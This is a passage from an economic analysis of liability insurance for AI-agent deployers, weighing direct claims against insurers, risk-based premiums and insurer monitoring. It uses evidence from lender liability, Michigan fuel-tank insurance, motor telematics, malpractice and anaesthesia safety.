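The formula counts one year's savings, but safer settings may last longer. If the deployer renews its policy at the same premium and the audit still works in the second year, the insurer saves $35,000 over the two years even at a *t* of 0.70. A better than one-in-seven chance of such a renewal would justify the audit without any direct claim. On the other hand, the deployer might use the audit report to get a lower price from a rival insurer, which would then benefit from an audit the first insurer paid for. Customer loyalty could therefore matter as much as the law on direct claims when an insurer decides whether to pay for an audit.

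Rivals can also copy what an insurer learns. An insurer that spends heavily to find out which backup arrangements survive a mass deletion will probably put the answer in its application form, where any competitor can read it. Siegelman and Parchomovsky doubt that individual insurers can bear the high cost of developing preventive technology. A direct claim would not stop this copying, but it would raise the value of research that insurers fund jointly, as American car insurers fund crash tests.

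Legal costs give the insurer more reason to prevent accidents, because it usually pays for the defence as well as the damages. If each accident in the example cost $600,000 to defend, the audit would save another $3,000 a year, enough to make it worthwhile at a *t* of 0.70. Direct claims might reduce the cost of each dispute by settling everything in one lawsuit, or increase total costs by bringing in victims who would otherwise have given up.

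Insurance can also change the behaviour of people outside the contract, which Siegelman and Parchomovsky call third-party moral hazard. In their example, a person with $10,000 faces a claim for $100,000. The lawsuit costs each side $5,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the defendant has no insurance, paying for the defence leaves only $5,000 to collect, so the claimant would lose $4,500 on average by suing. If the defendant has full insurance, including for legal costs, the claimant would gain $5,000 on average with the same evidence.

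Siegelman and Parchomovsky regard the welfare effect of extra lawsuits as ambiguous, since insurance encourages valid claims that people would otherwise have abandoned as well as weak or dishonest ones. A direct claim could strengthen both effects by making it more obvious that an insurer will pay. As an example of a dishonest claim, they describe a video in which a man wheels his motorcycle into a slow-moving car and pretends to be hurt, then runs away when the driver mentions her dashboard camera. If an AI agent accepts instructions from strangers by email, somebody could similarly induce a mistake and then claim for the damage.

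A deductible does not deter people who claim directly against the insurer from inventing losses, because the deployer pays it. Auditing an agent's permissions will not stop them either, so if many claims are false, audits remove a smaller share of the insurer's costs. The insurer then has more reason to collect evidence of what happened. Some motor insurers require or reward dashboard cameras, which record other people as well as the driver, and an insurer of AI agents could demand detailed logs for the same reason. It would then be monitoring the deployer too, even if it wanted the logs only to catch fraud.

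### Firms that cannot pay and precautions that insurers cannot see

The formula takes the deployer's level of care as given, whereas Shavell's models start from the choice of how much care to take. In the simplest one, a firm must pay for any harm it causes, has enough money to do so, and buys insurance at a price equal to the insurer's expected payout. If a $1,000 precaution would cut the probability of a $100,000 loss from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, it would prevent $3,000 of harm on average.

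If the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precaution, it charges $3,000 less for full cover when the firm does, so the firm spends the $1,000 despite being insured. If the insurer cannot see the precaution, full cover costs $10,000 either way and the firm has no reason to take it. The firm may then prefer to insure only $60,000 of the loss. Because it would bear the other $40,000 itself, the precaution would reduce its expected loss by $1,200. The insurer can predict that the firm will take the precaution, and so can charge $4,200 for the partial cover. Shavell concludes that governments have no reason to restrict liability insurance when firms can pay for the harm they do and cannot escape liability, even if insurers cannot see what precautions firms take.

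A judgment-proof firm with just $20,000 saves only $600 by taking the same precaution, so it will probably not bother. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, because four-fifths of the $10,000 premium would cover damages it could never pay. Requiring it to buy full insurance leads it to take the right level of care if the insurer can observe its precautions. Otherwise, the firm takes no care, and the requirement may make accidents more likely. Shavell finds that banning liability insurance might do more good in that case. He acknowledges that these outcomes are less extreme in practice when insurers raise premiums after claims.

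A direct claim gives insurers more reason to find out how carefully deployers use their agents, but it does not give them the ability to do so. This is a serious problem for a law that combines direct claims with compulsory insurance. An engineer who cannot tell a safe deployment from a dangerous one will not reduce the risk much, so *r* will be close to zero, and raising *t* will do little except increase the premium.

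Shavell describes how an insurer that cannot judge a customer's care in advance can still encourage it. The insurer may be able to judge care after an accident, and can refuse to pay if the customer fell below an agreed standard. This threat gives the customer the same incentive as a discount would. However, where a statute bars the insurer from using that defence against victims, the insurer must pay them and can only try to recover the money from its customer, which does not deter a deployer with no assets.

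Insurers can usually measure how much of an activity a customer does more easily than how carefully the customer does it. Shavell's examples are miles driven and gallons of oil shipped. For AI agents, the equivalent might be the number of transactions they handle. If direct claims raised the premium per thousand transactions, deployers would have a reason to use agents less for work that was barely worth the risk. That could reduce harm even if insurers never checked the agents' permission settings.

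In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2004) considers a person with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, cutting the probability of harm by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to that person. With $500,000 of cover from an insurer that can see the improvement, it is worth $500 in lower premiums. If the insurer cannot see it, insurance can weaken the incentive. An accident would still bankrupt the person, but after paying a $10,000 premium they have only $90,000 left to lose, so they have less reason to be careful.

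### Making lenders liable for their borrowers

Economists have studied a close parallel to the direct claim, in which the law makes a bank pay for a borrower's pollution when the borrower cannot afford to clean it up. Like an insurer, the bank does not run the borrower's business, but it has money, sets terms, and may be able to insist on precautions. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, built a model in which making the bank liable could cause more accidents.

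The reason resembles Shavell's point about premiums. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm will keep $300,000 after repaying its loan if nothing goes wrong, and nothing if an accident bankrupts it. A liable bank must recover the expected cost of accidents, so it adds $50,000 to the repayments. It can collect this extra money only if the firm survives. The firm now has $250,000 to lose from an accident instead of $300,000, so it has less reason to be careful. Pitchford found that making the bank partly liable worked better than making it fully liable or not liable at all.

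The result depends on competition and on the bank having no good way to observe or reward safety. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2005) summarises a reply by the economist Dieter Balkenborg, who showed that liability can improve safety when the lender has most of the bargaining power. Such a lender already earns more than it needs to, so it can afford to give the firm better terms for avoiding accidents. In a reply also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (2001) accepted that bargaining power and deep pockets reduce the perverse effect. Insurers competing hard for deployers' business would resemble the banks in the original model, whereas one of the few insurers willing to cover AI agents could demand more from deployers.

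Another reply was that Pitchford's original model allowed for only one kind of accident, one large enough to destroy the firm. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, explains that lenders can do better if minor spills also occur and the same precautions prevent both kinds. The lender can punish a minor spill while the firm still has money, and reward a clean record, provided the firm cannot hide spills. AI agents may produce many such warnings, for instance when one tries to delete files it has no permission to touch. An insurer that received those logs could charge for carelessness before anyone suffered a loss.

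Boyer and Laffont found that full liability for the lender gave the right levels of both safety and lending if the lender could see the firm's profits and precautions. If the firm could hide its profits, full liability led to too little lending, and partial liability worked better. An insurer facing direct claims might likewise offer too little cover. Boyer and Laffont also assume that the bank monitors the firm and the insurer does not, because only the bank's relationship with the firm justifies the cost of monitoring. Models of lender liability may therefore not predict what insurers will do.

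Under CERCLA, a 1980 American statute on contaminated land, a bank that took part in managing a polluting business could have to pay for the clean-up. Some courts asked whether the bank had been involved in the business's daily operations. This gave banks a reason to stay out of those operations, much as a negligent-oversight claim gives insurers a reason not to inspect. In *Fleet Factors* (1990), a federal appeals court went further and held that a bank could be liable if its financial role gave it the capacity to influence how the borrower handled waste. The court expected this to encourage lenders to monitor borrowers' waste treatment. Congress overturned the capacity-to-influence test in 1996.

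Bellon compared factories in the region bound by *Fleet Factors* with factories elsewhere, before and after 1996. When banks' exposure fell, factories in the region increased the pollution covered by the statute by 13.7 per cent relative to the others, and became 17.54 per cent more likely to break an environmental rule at least once. Production and pollution the statute did not cover did not change noticeably. The effects were stronger among firms close to bankruptcy. A 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* reports that affected firms cut investment in pollution control by 14.7 per cent, and that lenders facing more liability charged more and possibly used shorter loans to monitor borrowers.

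Pollution rose after the 1996 law reduced banks' liability for their borrowers' pollution, the opposite of what Pitchford's original model predicts. The law also promised banks that they could inspect a borrower's site or demand environmental precautions without becoming liable. If fear of liability had been the main thing stopping banks from supervising their borrowers, pollution should have fallen. The rise suggests that having money at stake mattered more to the banks than being free to inspect safely, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make insurers pay.

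In one respect, the comparison with banks overstates an insurer's reasons to prevent harm. The average clean-up cost about $30 million in 1995, and the statute set no ceiling on what a liable bank might owe. A bank also risks losing the money it lent, and it can refuse to lend again. An insurer with a $1 million policy limit has much less to lose, and a direct claim normally does not change that limit.

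## Whether insurance premiums make people and firms more careful

An insurer that wants fewer accidents can charge a deployer less for keeping separate backups and let the deployer decide whether the saving justifies the effort. A direct claim should make such discounts larger. In the earlier audit example, the largest discount an insurer could afford rose from $17,500 to $23,750. Whether the extra $6,250 would prevent any accidents depends on how people respond to the price of insurance.

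Early nineteenth-century American courts and legal writers feared that insuring people against their own negligence would make them more negligent. Abraham's *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (2005) describes how judges dropped this objection, partly because they saw that insurers could charge riskier customers more. Reformers then neglected this idea for decades because they cared mainly about compensating injured workers and road users. Some of the best evidence on whether such pricing makes customers more careful comes from petrol stations.

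### Fuel tanks in Michigan

In the late 1980s, American federal rules began to require owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Owners needed at least $1 million of cover per leak to clean up the site and compensate other people. They could buy private insurance or join a state fund, and Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a fund in 1988 or 1989. State funds typically charged about $100 a tank each year, whether the tank was new fibreglass or old steel, and raised most of their money from a tax on fuel.

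By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois kept its fund going by raising its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to find private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether private premiums made owners more careful, following about 236,000 tanks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

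| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, as one would expect from federal standards that gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old steel tanks against corrosion or stop using them. But the fall in Michigan's leak rate exceeded the fall in Illinois's by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites, which is 23 per cent of Michigan's starting rate. Across Michigan's 26,000 or so sites, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. An average clean-up cost $125,000, so the state avoided about $400 million in clean-ups. This figure excludes any harm to health from polluted water and does not subtract what owners spent on better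 tanks.

Private insurers charged very different prices for different tanks. In 2004, Zurich charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more to buy than a basic single-walled one, but saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after allowing for interest. A previous leak added 10 to 20 per cent to the premium. Some insurers would not cover the worst tanks. In 1997, one of three insurers declined to cover a set of unprotected steel tanks from 1975, and the other two quoted $3,800 and $5,610 a year.

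These prices gave owners a reason to replace old tanks before they leaked. Yin and colleagues estimate that the owner of three single-walled tanks, all 25 years old, would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them this year instead of next. Doing the work a year early would cost roughly $2,700, mostly in interest. An owner covered by a state fund would face the same cost but save nothing on premiums.

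Owners in Michigan removed tanks and closed sites, and each response accounts for about half of the extra fall compared with Illinois. At sites that stayed open throughout, the average number of tanks per site fell by 16 per cent in Michigan and hardly changed in Illinois, where the number over 20 years old rose by 31 per cent. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its sites than Illinois, but the ones that closed had leaked more often, which suggests that high premiums led the worst sites to close.

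The estimate has weaknesses. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The actual rate was 27 per cent lower than that, but on this stricter comparison Michigan avoided about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200. Installation dates were missing for 14 per cent of tanks in Michigan and 53 per cent in Illinois, and nobody had collected records of what each owner spent on prevention. Only one of the three states switched, so another change in Michigan in 1995 could have contributed. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the test in nine states that later closed their funds.

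Privately insured owners might also have kept leaks secret to protect their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because hiding a leak was risky. Federal law allowed penalties of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak, state inspectors visited 30 to 40 per cent of Michigan's sites each year, and buyers of petrol stations normally tested the soil. Owners who reported a leak promptly could also have their insurer pay for the clean-up. Few of these pressures would apply to a firm whose agent had quietly deleted some of a client's records.

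The Michigan study tests risk-based premiums, not direct claims. The switch to private insurers changed who provided the cover and how they priced it, but it gave no one a new right to sue an insurer and left victims' rights against tank owners the same. The study also does not compare insured owners with uninsured ones. It shows that private insurers did better than a state fund that had given owners almost no reason to be careful. Following Abraham and Schwarcz's objection, the insurers may only have undone some of the damage that cheap public cover had caused.

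Still, the tank prices show how a direct claim might work. Suppose insurers had avoided a fifth of the losses they covered, and competition had forced them to cut all premiums by a fifth. The owner of the 25-year-old tanks would then have saved only about $2,600 by replacing them early, less than the $2,700 it cost, and might have waited. A direct claim that made insurers pay for those losses would have raised the saving above the cost. With 30-year-old tanks, the saving would have exceeded the cost either way, so a direct claim, as with audits, changes only the decisions that were already close.

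The high premiums that had discouraged leaky tanks also gave tank owners a reason to lobby for public cover, and Michigan later went back to it. The Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks* (2015) describes a law that created a new clean-up fund in December 2014, financed by a fee on each gallon of fuel. The Arab American News reported that the Michigan Petroleum Association, a trade group, had worked with legislators on the law, and that station owners expected to save thousands of dollars a year on "costly tank insurance". Federal regulators accepted the fund as proof that an owner could pay for leaks, according to GGTM Law (2016).

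The new fund leaves owners with more to lose than the old one did. They must pay the first $50,000 of each claim, or $15,000 if they have fewer than eight tanks and pay $500 a year for each. An average clean-up costs $125,000, so a $50,000 deductible is 40 per cent of the cost. The fund can encourage care this way without assessing each tank, but only because it also requires owners to prove that they can pay the deductible. An AI deployer with no assets could not prove that.

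### Charging drivers for their records

Insurers can reward careful driving without knowing how somebody drives. They can adjust the premium after a claim, which is called experience rating. A driver who expects an accident to raise next year's premium has a reason to avoid one, even with full cover.

From 2015, China's insurance regulator increased the effect of past claims on the price of voluntary motor cover. Drivers with one claim in the previous year had paid 10 per cent more than drivers with none, and after the reform they paid 15 per cent more. The change was introduced region by region, which allowed a good test. In *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets*, Li and Zheng (2024) compared regions that had made the change with regions that had not yet made it, using more than seven million policies over four years.

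Liability claims fell by 28 per cent, or two a month for every 1,000 policies. Claims for damage to the driver's own car fell by 52 per cent, but Li and Zheng estimate that about 46 per cent of this fall came from drivers who still had accidents and chose not to claim. Small claims became rarer, and the average claim grew by about 690 yuan. An insurer that looked only at its total claims would have overestimated how much safer its customers had become.

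Li and Zheng use liability claims to measure safety because drivers have less choice about reporting them. But a driver can sometimes pay the other party in cash, and 28 per cent is a large response to a modest change in price, so some of that fall may also come from unreported accidents. Direct claims could reduce this problem, because the insured has less power to keep an accident off its record if victims can go straight to the insurer. The deployer in the deletion example might prefer to settle quietly with a few of the traders, and its insurer would then never learn that the agent had too much access. With a direct claim, any trader could tell the insurer. None of these studies measures that benefit, but it may be as important as the extra money that direct claims would make insurers pay.

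Experience rating also depends on insurers knowing what happened under earlier policies. *Effects of Insurance Incentives on Road Safety* (Dionne and Liu, 2021) studied an earlier pilot reform in one Chinese city, where premiums began to reflect past claims and traffic violations. It found less moral hazard there than in a city that had no reform. Li and Zheng point out that the pilot also required insurers to share claims records, so drivers could no longer escape a higher premium by switching companies. That makes it harder to say how much of the improvement came from the new prices. It also suggests that if AI insurers didn't share claims records, a deployer with a bad record could escape much of the penalty by switching insurers.

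Other penalties can have a similar effect. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, by Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues, uses evidence from Quebec's public insurance plan. Drivers there became more careful as they collected demerit points for traffic violations. They had more to lose from another violation as they came closer to losing their licences. An insurer that threatens not to renew a policy may have a similar influence if the customer cannot easily find cover elsewhere.

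Earlier research on experience rating gave mixed results, partly because many studies looked at whether drivers had fewer claims after a first one, and drivers may become more cautious after an accident simply because it frightened them. The Chinese reform avoids this problem because it changed the price for whole regions at a time, whether or not a driver had just had an accident.

### Watching how people drive

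Insurers can learn little about most drivers from their claims records. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) analysed American data in which the average driver had one liability claim every ten years. An insurer that relied only on claims might therefore need decades to distinguish careful drivers from lucky ones.

Monitoring is faster. Jin and Vasserman studied an American insurer that offered new customers a device that plugged into their cars and recorded mileage, speed, night driving and harsh braking for up to six months. Customers got a discount for joining, 4.6 per cent on average, and the insurer adjusted their later premiums based on how they had driven. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

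Drivers who accepted the device had about 30 per cent fewer claims while it was in the car than they would have had without it. Jin and Vasserman estimated this by comparing the rise in these drivers' claims after monitoring ended with the change in claims among drivers who had never joined. The estimate was 23 per cent before they adjusted for most people using the device for only part of the six months.

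The figure applies to the 10 to 20 per cent of new customers who volunteered for monitoring and completed it. The change in behaviour accounted for 64 per cent of the difference in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and the rest arose because the volunteers were already safer drivers. Jin and Vasserman expect that monitoring would have a smaller effect on people who refused it, since they may be less able to change how they drive. The average customer behaved as if being monitored cost them $93, so a small discount was not enough to attract most people.

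Claims rose after the device was removed. The insurer had already set each driver's later discount, so drivers had less to gain from being careful. A deployer could behave the same way, tightening an agent's permissions for an annual review and loosening them a week later. To keep the benefit, the insurer would have to keep monitoring and adjusting the premium.

Monitoring helped the insurer predict claims. Drivers with the best scores had about 60 per cent fewer claims in the next period than unmonitored drivers, while those with the worst scores had about 40 per cent more. The insurer kept these scores from its competitors. Jin and Vasserman modelled a rule requiring the insurer to share them. In the model, it offered weaker rewards for joining and collected less data, which left customers worse off. Shared claims records seem to help experience rating, but compulsory sharing of monitoring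 data could discourage insurers from collecting it. A regulator of AI insurance might reasonably require insurers to share accident reports but let them keep private the logs they had paid to collect.

More recent work tries to design better discounts. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) describes a system that adjusts each driver's reward as new driving data arrive. In its main simulation, the insurer's yearly cost, including the rewards, fell from $12.44 million to an average of $9.48 million. Those savings depend on a model of how drivers would respond. Percentage discounts worked less well when premiums started higher, because the insurer paid more in rewards for the same reduction in risk, and its total cost rose slightly.

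### When the law makes people insure

The studies so far are about what happens when insurers price risk more accurately. Making more people buy insurance may have the opposite effect. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American road deaths from 1970 to 1998. Most states made motor insurance compulsory during this period, so they could see what happened when previously uninsured drivers became insured.

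Road deaths rose as the share of uninsured drivers fell. Shavell's models predict this when insurers cannot see how careful their customers are. Premiums based on age and address did little to replace the fear of losing everything after an accident.

The method assumes that compulsory insurance affected deaths only by getting more people insured. As Cohen and Dehejia recognise, it also gave people who continued to drive uninsured a new reason to avoid accidents, because they were now breaking the law. If they did drive more carefully, the study understates the harm caused by the newly insured. It could also overstate that harm, for instance if states made insurance compulsory when they already expected more dangerous roads.

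Cohen and Dehejia also examined no-fault laws, under which injured people claim on their own insurance and have only a limited right to sue the driver responsible. They estimate that these limits on lawsuits increased road deaths by about 6 per cent. Some earlier studies found more deaths, some found no clear effect and one found fewer. Cohen and Dehejia argue that those studies did not separate the effect of the limits from that of compulsory insurance, which states introduced at the same time. Their result suggests that liability still deters insured drivers, perhaps because a claim raises their premium.

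The amount of cover may matter too, not just whether people have any. *On the Road Again* compares American states from 1982 to 2006 and finds higher death rates where legislatures had raised the minimum cover that drivers had to buy. This correlation is weaker evidence than the Chinese or Michigan studies, but it complicates the case for raising compulsory limits to remedy the low policy limits of small deployers. A higher limit would give the insurer more to lose from an accident and the deployer less. The second effect could be stronger unless the insurer can see what precautions the deployer takes.

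### Direct claims and motor premiums in Europe

European motor insurance combines direct claims with premiums based on drivers' records. In France, Portugal and the Netherlands, the government sets a standard scale of discounts and surcharges. Li and Zheng cite research which found that Portugal's scale sorted drivers poorly by risk but did encourage safer driving. The research can't show whether direct claims strengthened this effect, because Portuguese victims could claim directly against insurers throughout.

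None of the motor studies described here separates the effect of direct claims from the effect of pricing. Comparing EU countries would not help much, since all of them must provide the direct claim. The Chinese reform changed prices but not victims' rights. A better test would use a place where those rights changed while the pricing rules stayed the same. Louisiana's 2024 repeal of the direct claim comes close. A researcher could compare how insurers there priced and monitored trucking firms before and after the repeal, using neighbouring states as a control, but the state's other reforms and the exceptions in the repeal would make the results hard to interpret.

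The American monitoring programme shows that an insurer can measure and reward careful behaviour even when injured people have no general right to claim against it directly. The insurer expected to profit by finding and keeping safe customers. Competition for such customers could produce the same tools for AI agents before any legislature acts.

### Why doctors' premiums say little about their care

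Malpractice insurance pays patients whom a doctor has carelessly injured. American insurers usually base the premium mainly on the doctor's specialty and location, with smaller adjustments for the doctor's own record. A careful surgeon therefore may not pay much less than a careless one.

Specialty matters because some doctors face far more claims than others, however careful they are. A 2011 study by Anupam Jena and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* covered about 41,000 doctors insured by one large American company. Each year, 19.1 per cent of neurosurgeons faced a claim, compared with 2.6 per cent of psychiatrists. Location matters because damages laws and the size of jury awards differ from place to place.

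An individual doctor's record is less useful, since payments are rare. Across all specialties in the same study, only 1.6 per cent of doctors a year had a claim that led to a payment. At that rate, 85 per cent of doctors would go ten years without a payment, and at twice that rate 72 per cent still would. A large discount for ten years without a payment would therefore mostly reward luck. Claims can also take years to settle, so the record reflects how a doctor practised in the past.

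David Studdert and colleagues found in 2016 that about 1 per cent of American doctors accounted for 32 per cent of paid claims over ten years. An insurer can charge those doctors more or refuse to cover them. For other doctors, the insurer may do better to look at the hospital's record, because a hospital treats enough patients for its claims to show a pattern. Similarly, a firm running thousands of AI agents might build up a useful record within a year, while a five-person firm with one agent would, like most individual doctors, have too few claims to be informative.

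Researchers have tested whether the threat of liability makes medical care safer, usually by studying what happened when states capped damages or made it harder to sue. Michelle Mello and colleagues published a review of 37 such studies in *JAMA* in 2020, and most of the studies found no link between liability and the quality of care. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link.

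There are exceptions. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005, and found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common afterwards. But Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found no measurable harm to patients in the American military health system, where serving members could not sue over their treatment in military hospitals but their families could. Doctors there spent about 5 per cent less on hospital care for patients who could not sue.

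A cap on damages reduces what an insurer expects to pay, so it is roughly the reverse of a direct claim. If insurers' payouts strongly influenced how carefully they supervised doctors, caps should have made patients noticeably less safe. Most studies do not find that, which weakens the case that direct claims would turn insurers into overseers. One explanation is that premiums never passed much of the cost of carelessness on to the careless doctor, so lowering the cost made little difference. Another is that so few injured patients claim.

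### Whether AI agents meet the same conditions

Premiums seem to have encouraged care most where insurers could see precautions, losses were frequent enough to learn from, the technology changed slowly, and customers could not go without cover. AI agents only partly meet these conditions.

Insurers can easily check some precautions, such as whether an agent has permission to delete records, whether the backups are separate and whether a person must approve large changes. These resemble the age and wall type of a fuel tank. But a deployer can change an agent's permissions in a minute, much faster than an owner can replace a buried tank, so the insurer would need continuing access to settings or logs. Judging whether the agent will misunderstand an unusual instruction is also much harder. Insurers could therefore price the safeguards around an agent sooner than the agent's own reliability.

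AI insurers do not yet have the loss records that motor insurers have. A driver may make only one liability claim in ten years, but an insurer with a million such customers sees 100,000 claims a year and can learn which cars and habits are dangerous. Motor insurers also use data on harsh braking, which happens far more often than crashes. AI insurers could similarly use agents' near misses, such as blocked deletions, to fill some of the gap in their records. They would first have to establish that near misses predict real losses. A deployer that blocked and reported every near miss should also not pay more than one that kept no logs.

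The comparison is weakest on technology. Zurich could set different prices for tanks up to 35 years old because steel corrodes fairly predictably. Developers replace AI models within months, and a deployer may switch to a new one without changing anything else, so a clean record with last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. Separate backups and narrow permissions should remain useful with any model, which is another reason to base discounts on them.

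Michigan's tank owners had to pay the higher premium, improve their tanks or close. Deployers of AI agents generally have no duty to insure against the harm their agents do, so a deployer that dislikes its premium can cancel the policy and keep the agent running. Legislators decide whether to make this insurance compulsory.

Making cover compulsory would solve that problem, but evidence from American roads suggests it could backfire if insurers still could not tell a well-run agent from a dangerous one. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring deployers to share their logs and permission settings with insurers as soon as cover becomes compulsory, and by leaving deployers a deductible large enough that accidents would still be expensive for them.

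## Whether insurers' inspections prevent harm, and who pays when they fail

A deployer with a high premium may want to make its agent safer but not know which permission to remove. An insurer can inspect the deployment or share what it has learned from other customers' accidents. Anaesthesia is the most encouraging example of insurers helping this way, and cyber insurance has a much worse record.

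### Monitoring patients under anaesthesia

In the mid-1980s, anaesthetists were 3 per cent of American doctors with malpractice insurance but accounted for 11 per cent of the money insurers paid out, according to OpenAnesthesia. Some of the most serious claims involved injuries from lack of oxygen. Two devices that could warn of this danger early became cheap and easy to use at about that time: the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath.

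In 1984, the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the University of Washington began studying malpractice claims that insurers had closed, whether by payment or otherwise. Insurers supplied the files, but volunteer anaesthetists collected the data from them and the society paid for the work (Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation [APSF], 2001). The files were valuable because they contained detailed investigations of severe injuries, which any one hospital would rarely see. They were less useful for studying minor harm such as damaged teeth.

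Doctors at Harvard's hospitals drew up guidelines for monitoring patients, and the national anaesthetists' society later published its own standards. Insurers then began to reward doctors who followed them. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, describes a 1987 agreement between Massachusetts anaesthetists and a state-controlled malpractice insurer. Anaesthetists who used both monitoring devices where appropriate, and always followed the society's standards, got a discount of 15 or 20 per cent, depending on the type of policy. Their basic rate also fell, from five times the rate for the lowest-risk doctors to three times by July 1990.

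Before the agreement, the Massachusetts insurer averaged six to eight claims a year for hypoxic injury. It received six in the second half of 1987, all against anaesthetists who were outside the programme and had not made full use of the monitors. It received none between January 1988 and March 1989, and two in the next eleven months. Investigators traced one of those to faulty equipment, and in the other the anaesthetist had used a capnograph but no oximeter. Pierce's *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* gives a much higher figure for the earlier period, 27 major hypoxic claims in the eighteen months to the end of 1986, but also reports none in 1988.

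Insurers elsewhere adopted similar schemes. In Texas, the discount for following the standards rose from 6 to 25 per cent in three years. A Californian insurer was writing the standards into its policies, according to APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*. In 1990, LAMMICO in Louisiana made pulse oximeters compulsory for the anaesthetists it covered and gave them a 20 per cent discount. Victims in Louisiana could sue insurers directly at the time, but a Kansas insurer offered a 25 per cent discount without any such law. The right to sue insurers directly made no obvious difference to how hard they pushed for safer practice.

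### How much credit insurers deserve

Anaesthesia became far safer, though estimates of the change vary. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a review in which deaths fell from one in 10,000 procedures to one in 200,000, and notes that the review gave no data on statistical significance. *Litigation Improves Patient Safety*, a document from the campaign group Center for Justice & Democracy, quotes the law professor George Annas, who said deaths fell from one in 5,000 to about one in 250,000 and credited lawsuits.

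Baker and Silver, in *How Liability Insurers Protect Patients and Improve Safety*, credit insurers with contributing to patient safety more generally. Pierce, who was president of the APSF, believed that the standards and monitors deserved considerable credit for the fall in anaesthesia claims, but described the causes as "hotly debated". Doctors were also better trained, hospitals had reorganised their anaesthesia departments, and everyone had grown more interested in managing risk.

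The timing suggests that discounts were not essential. Harvard's own insurer had seen no major catastrophe during an operation in some 280,000 anaesthetics since August 1985, and that run began almost two years before the Massachusetts agreement. An insurer in Colorado published safety guidelines but did not require anyone to follow them or offer a discount, and its claims also fell. Good advice may have been enough, or claims may have been falling everywhere. The comparison within Massachusetts is also limited because the anaesthetists who joined the programme may already have been more careful than the others.

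High premiums seem to have mattered before any insurer set conditions. LSU Law's *The End of the Crisis* argues that they drove many marginal doctors out of anaesthesia, partly because part-time practitioners had to pay the full rate. It gives even more weight to the pressure that premiums put on the professional societies. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* also links the Harvard guidelines to insurance costs, but includes a 1982 television documentary about anaesthesia deaths among the other influences. The anaesthetist David Gaba told Medical Economics that the specialty's leaders understood they needed better ways to look after patients as well as changes in the law.

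Insurers probably sped up the use of precautions that doctors had identified and were already starting to adopt. Some insurers did more than offer discounts. APSF's *Insurer Studies, Cuts Risks* describes one whose reviews of hospital cases led departments to improve their records and replace old equipment. But these insurers could rely on a profession that studied its own mistakes and agreed on a remedy. Firms that deploy AI agents range from archives to estate agents, and they have no comparable professional society to review their claims files.

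Ownership may have helped too. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known successes of regulation by insurance involve mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders. Doctors owned the Kansas insurer, for example, so they benefited both from paying less and from their company's lower losses. The Massachusetts insurer was not a mutual, so ownership cannot be the whole explanation.

The fall in anaesthetists' malpractice premiums lasted. The average anaesthetist paid $18,112 in 1985, which Medical Economics later calculated was about 59 per cent more, after inflation, than anaesthetists were paying at the time of its calculation. *The specialty facing mounting malpractice insurance costs*, from Becker's ASC, quotes an insurance group's more recent average of $21,000 to $23,000. That is only a little more in cash, although consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985.

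Other risks proved harder to reduce. The Doctors Company's *Anesthesiology Closed Claims Study* found no overall change in how often people made claims against anaesthetists at one large insurer between 2005 and 2013. Urman, Boden and colleagues (2026), in *Medication Safety in Anesthesiology*, examined a national insurer's claims from 2012 to 2022 and found that drug errors remained a problem despite longstanding guidelines. An oximeter warns of low oxygen whatever the cause, but no single device catches every wrong drug or dose. Similarly, a rule that AI agents cannot delete backups might prevent one kind of disaster very well but do nothing to prevent others.

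### Cyber insurers and their questionnaires

Cyber insurance covers events such as the theft of customer data and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure to attack and would find AI risks harder to reduce.

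A cyber insurer usually assesses a company by sending it a long questionnaire. The company might truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even though one old login lacks it. Many insurers avoid more accurate checks because customers and brokers dislike intrusive assessments and could go to a competitor. Since the answers reveal so little about risk, insurers set most premiums by revenue or industry. A company that improves its security may therefore pay the same premium as before.

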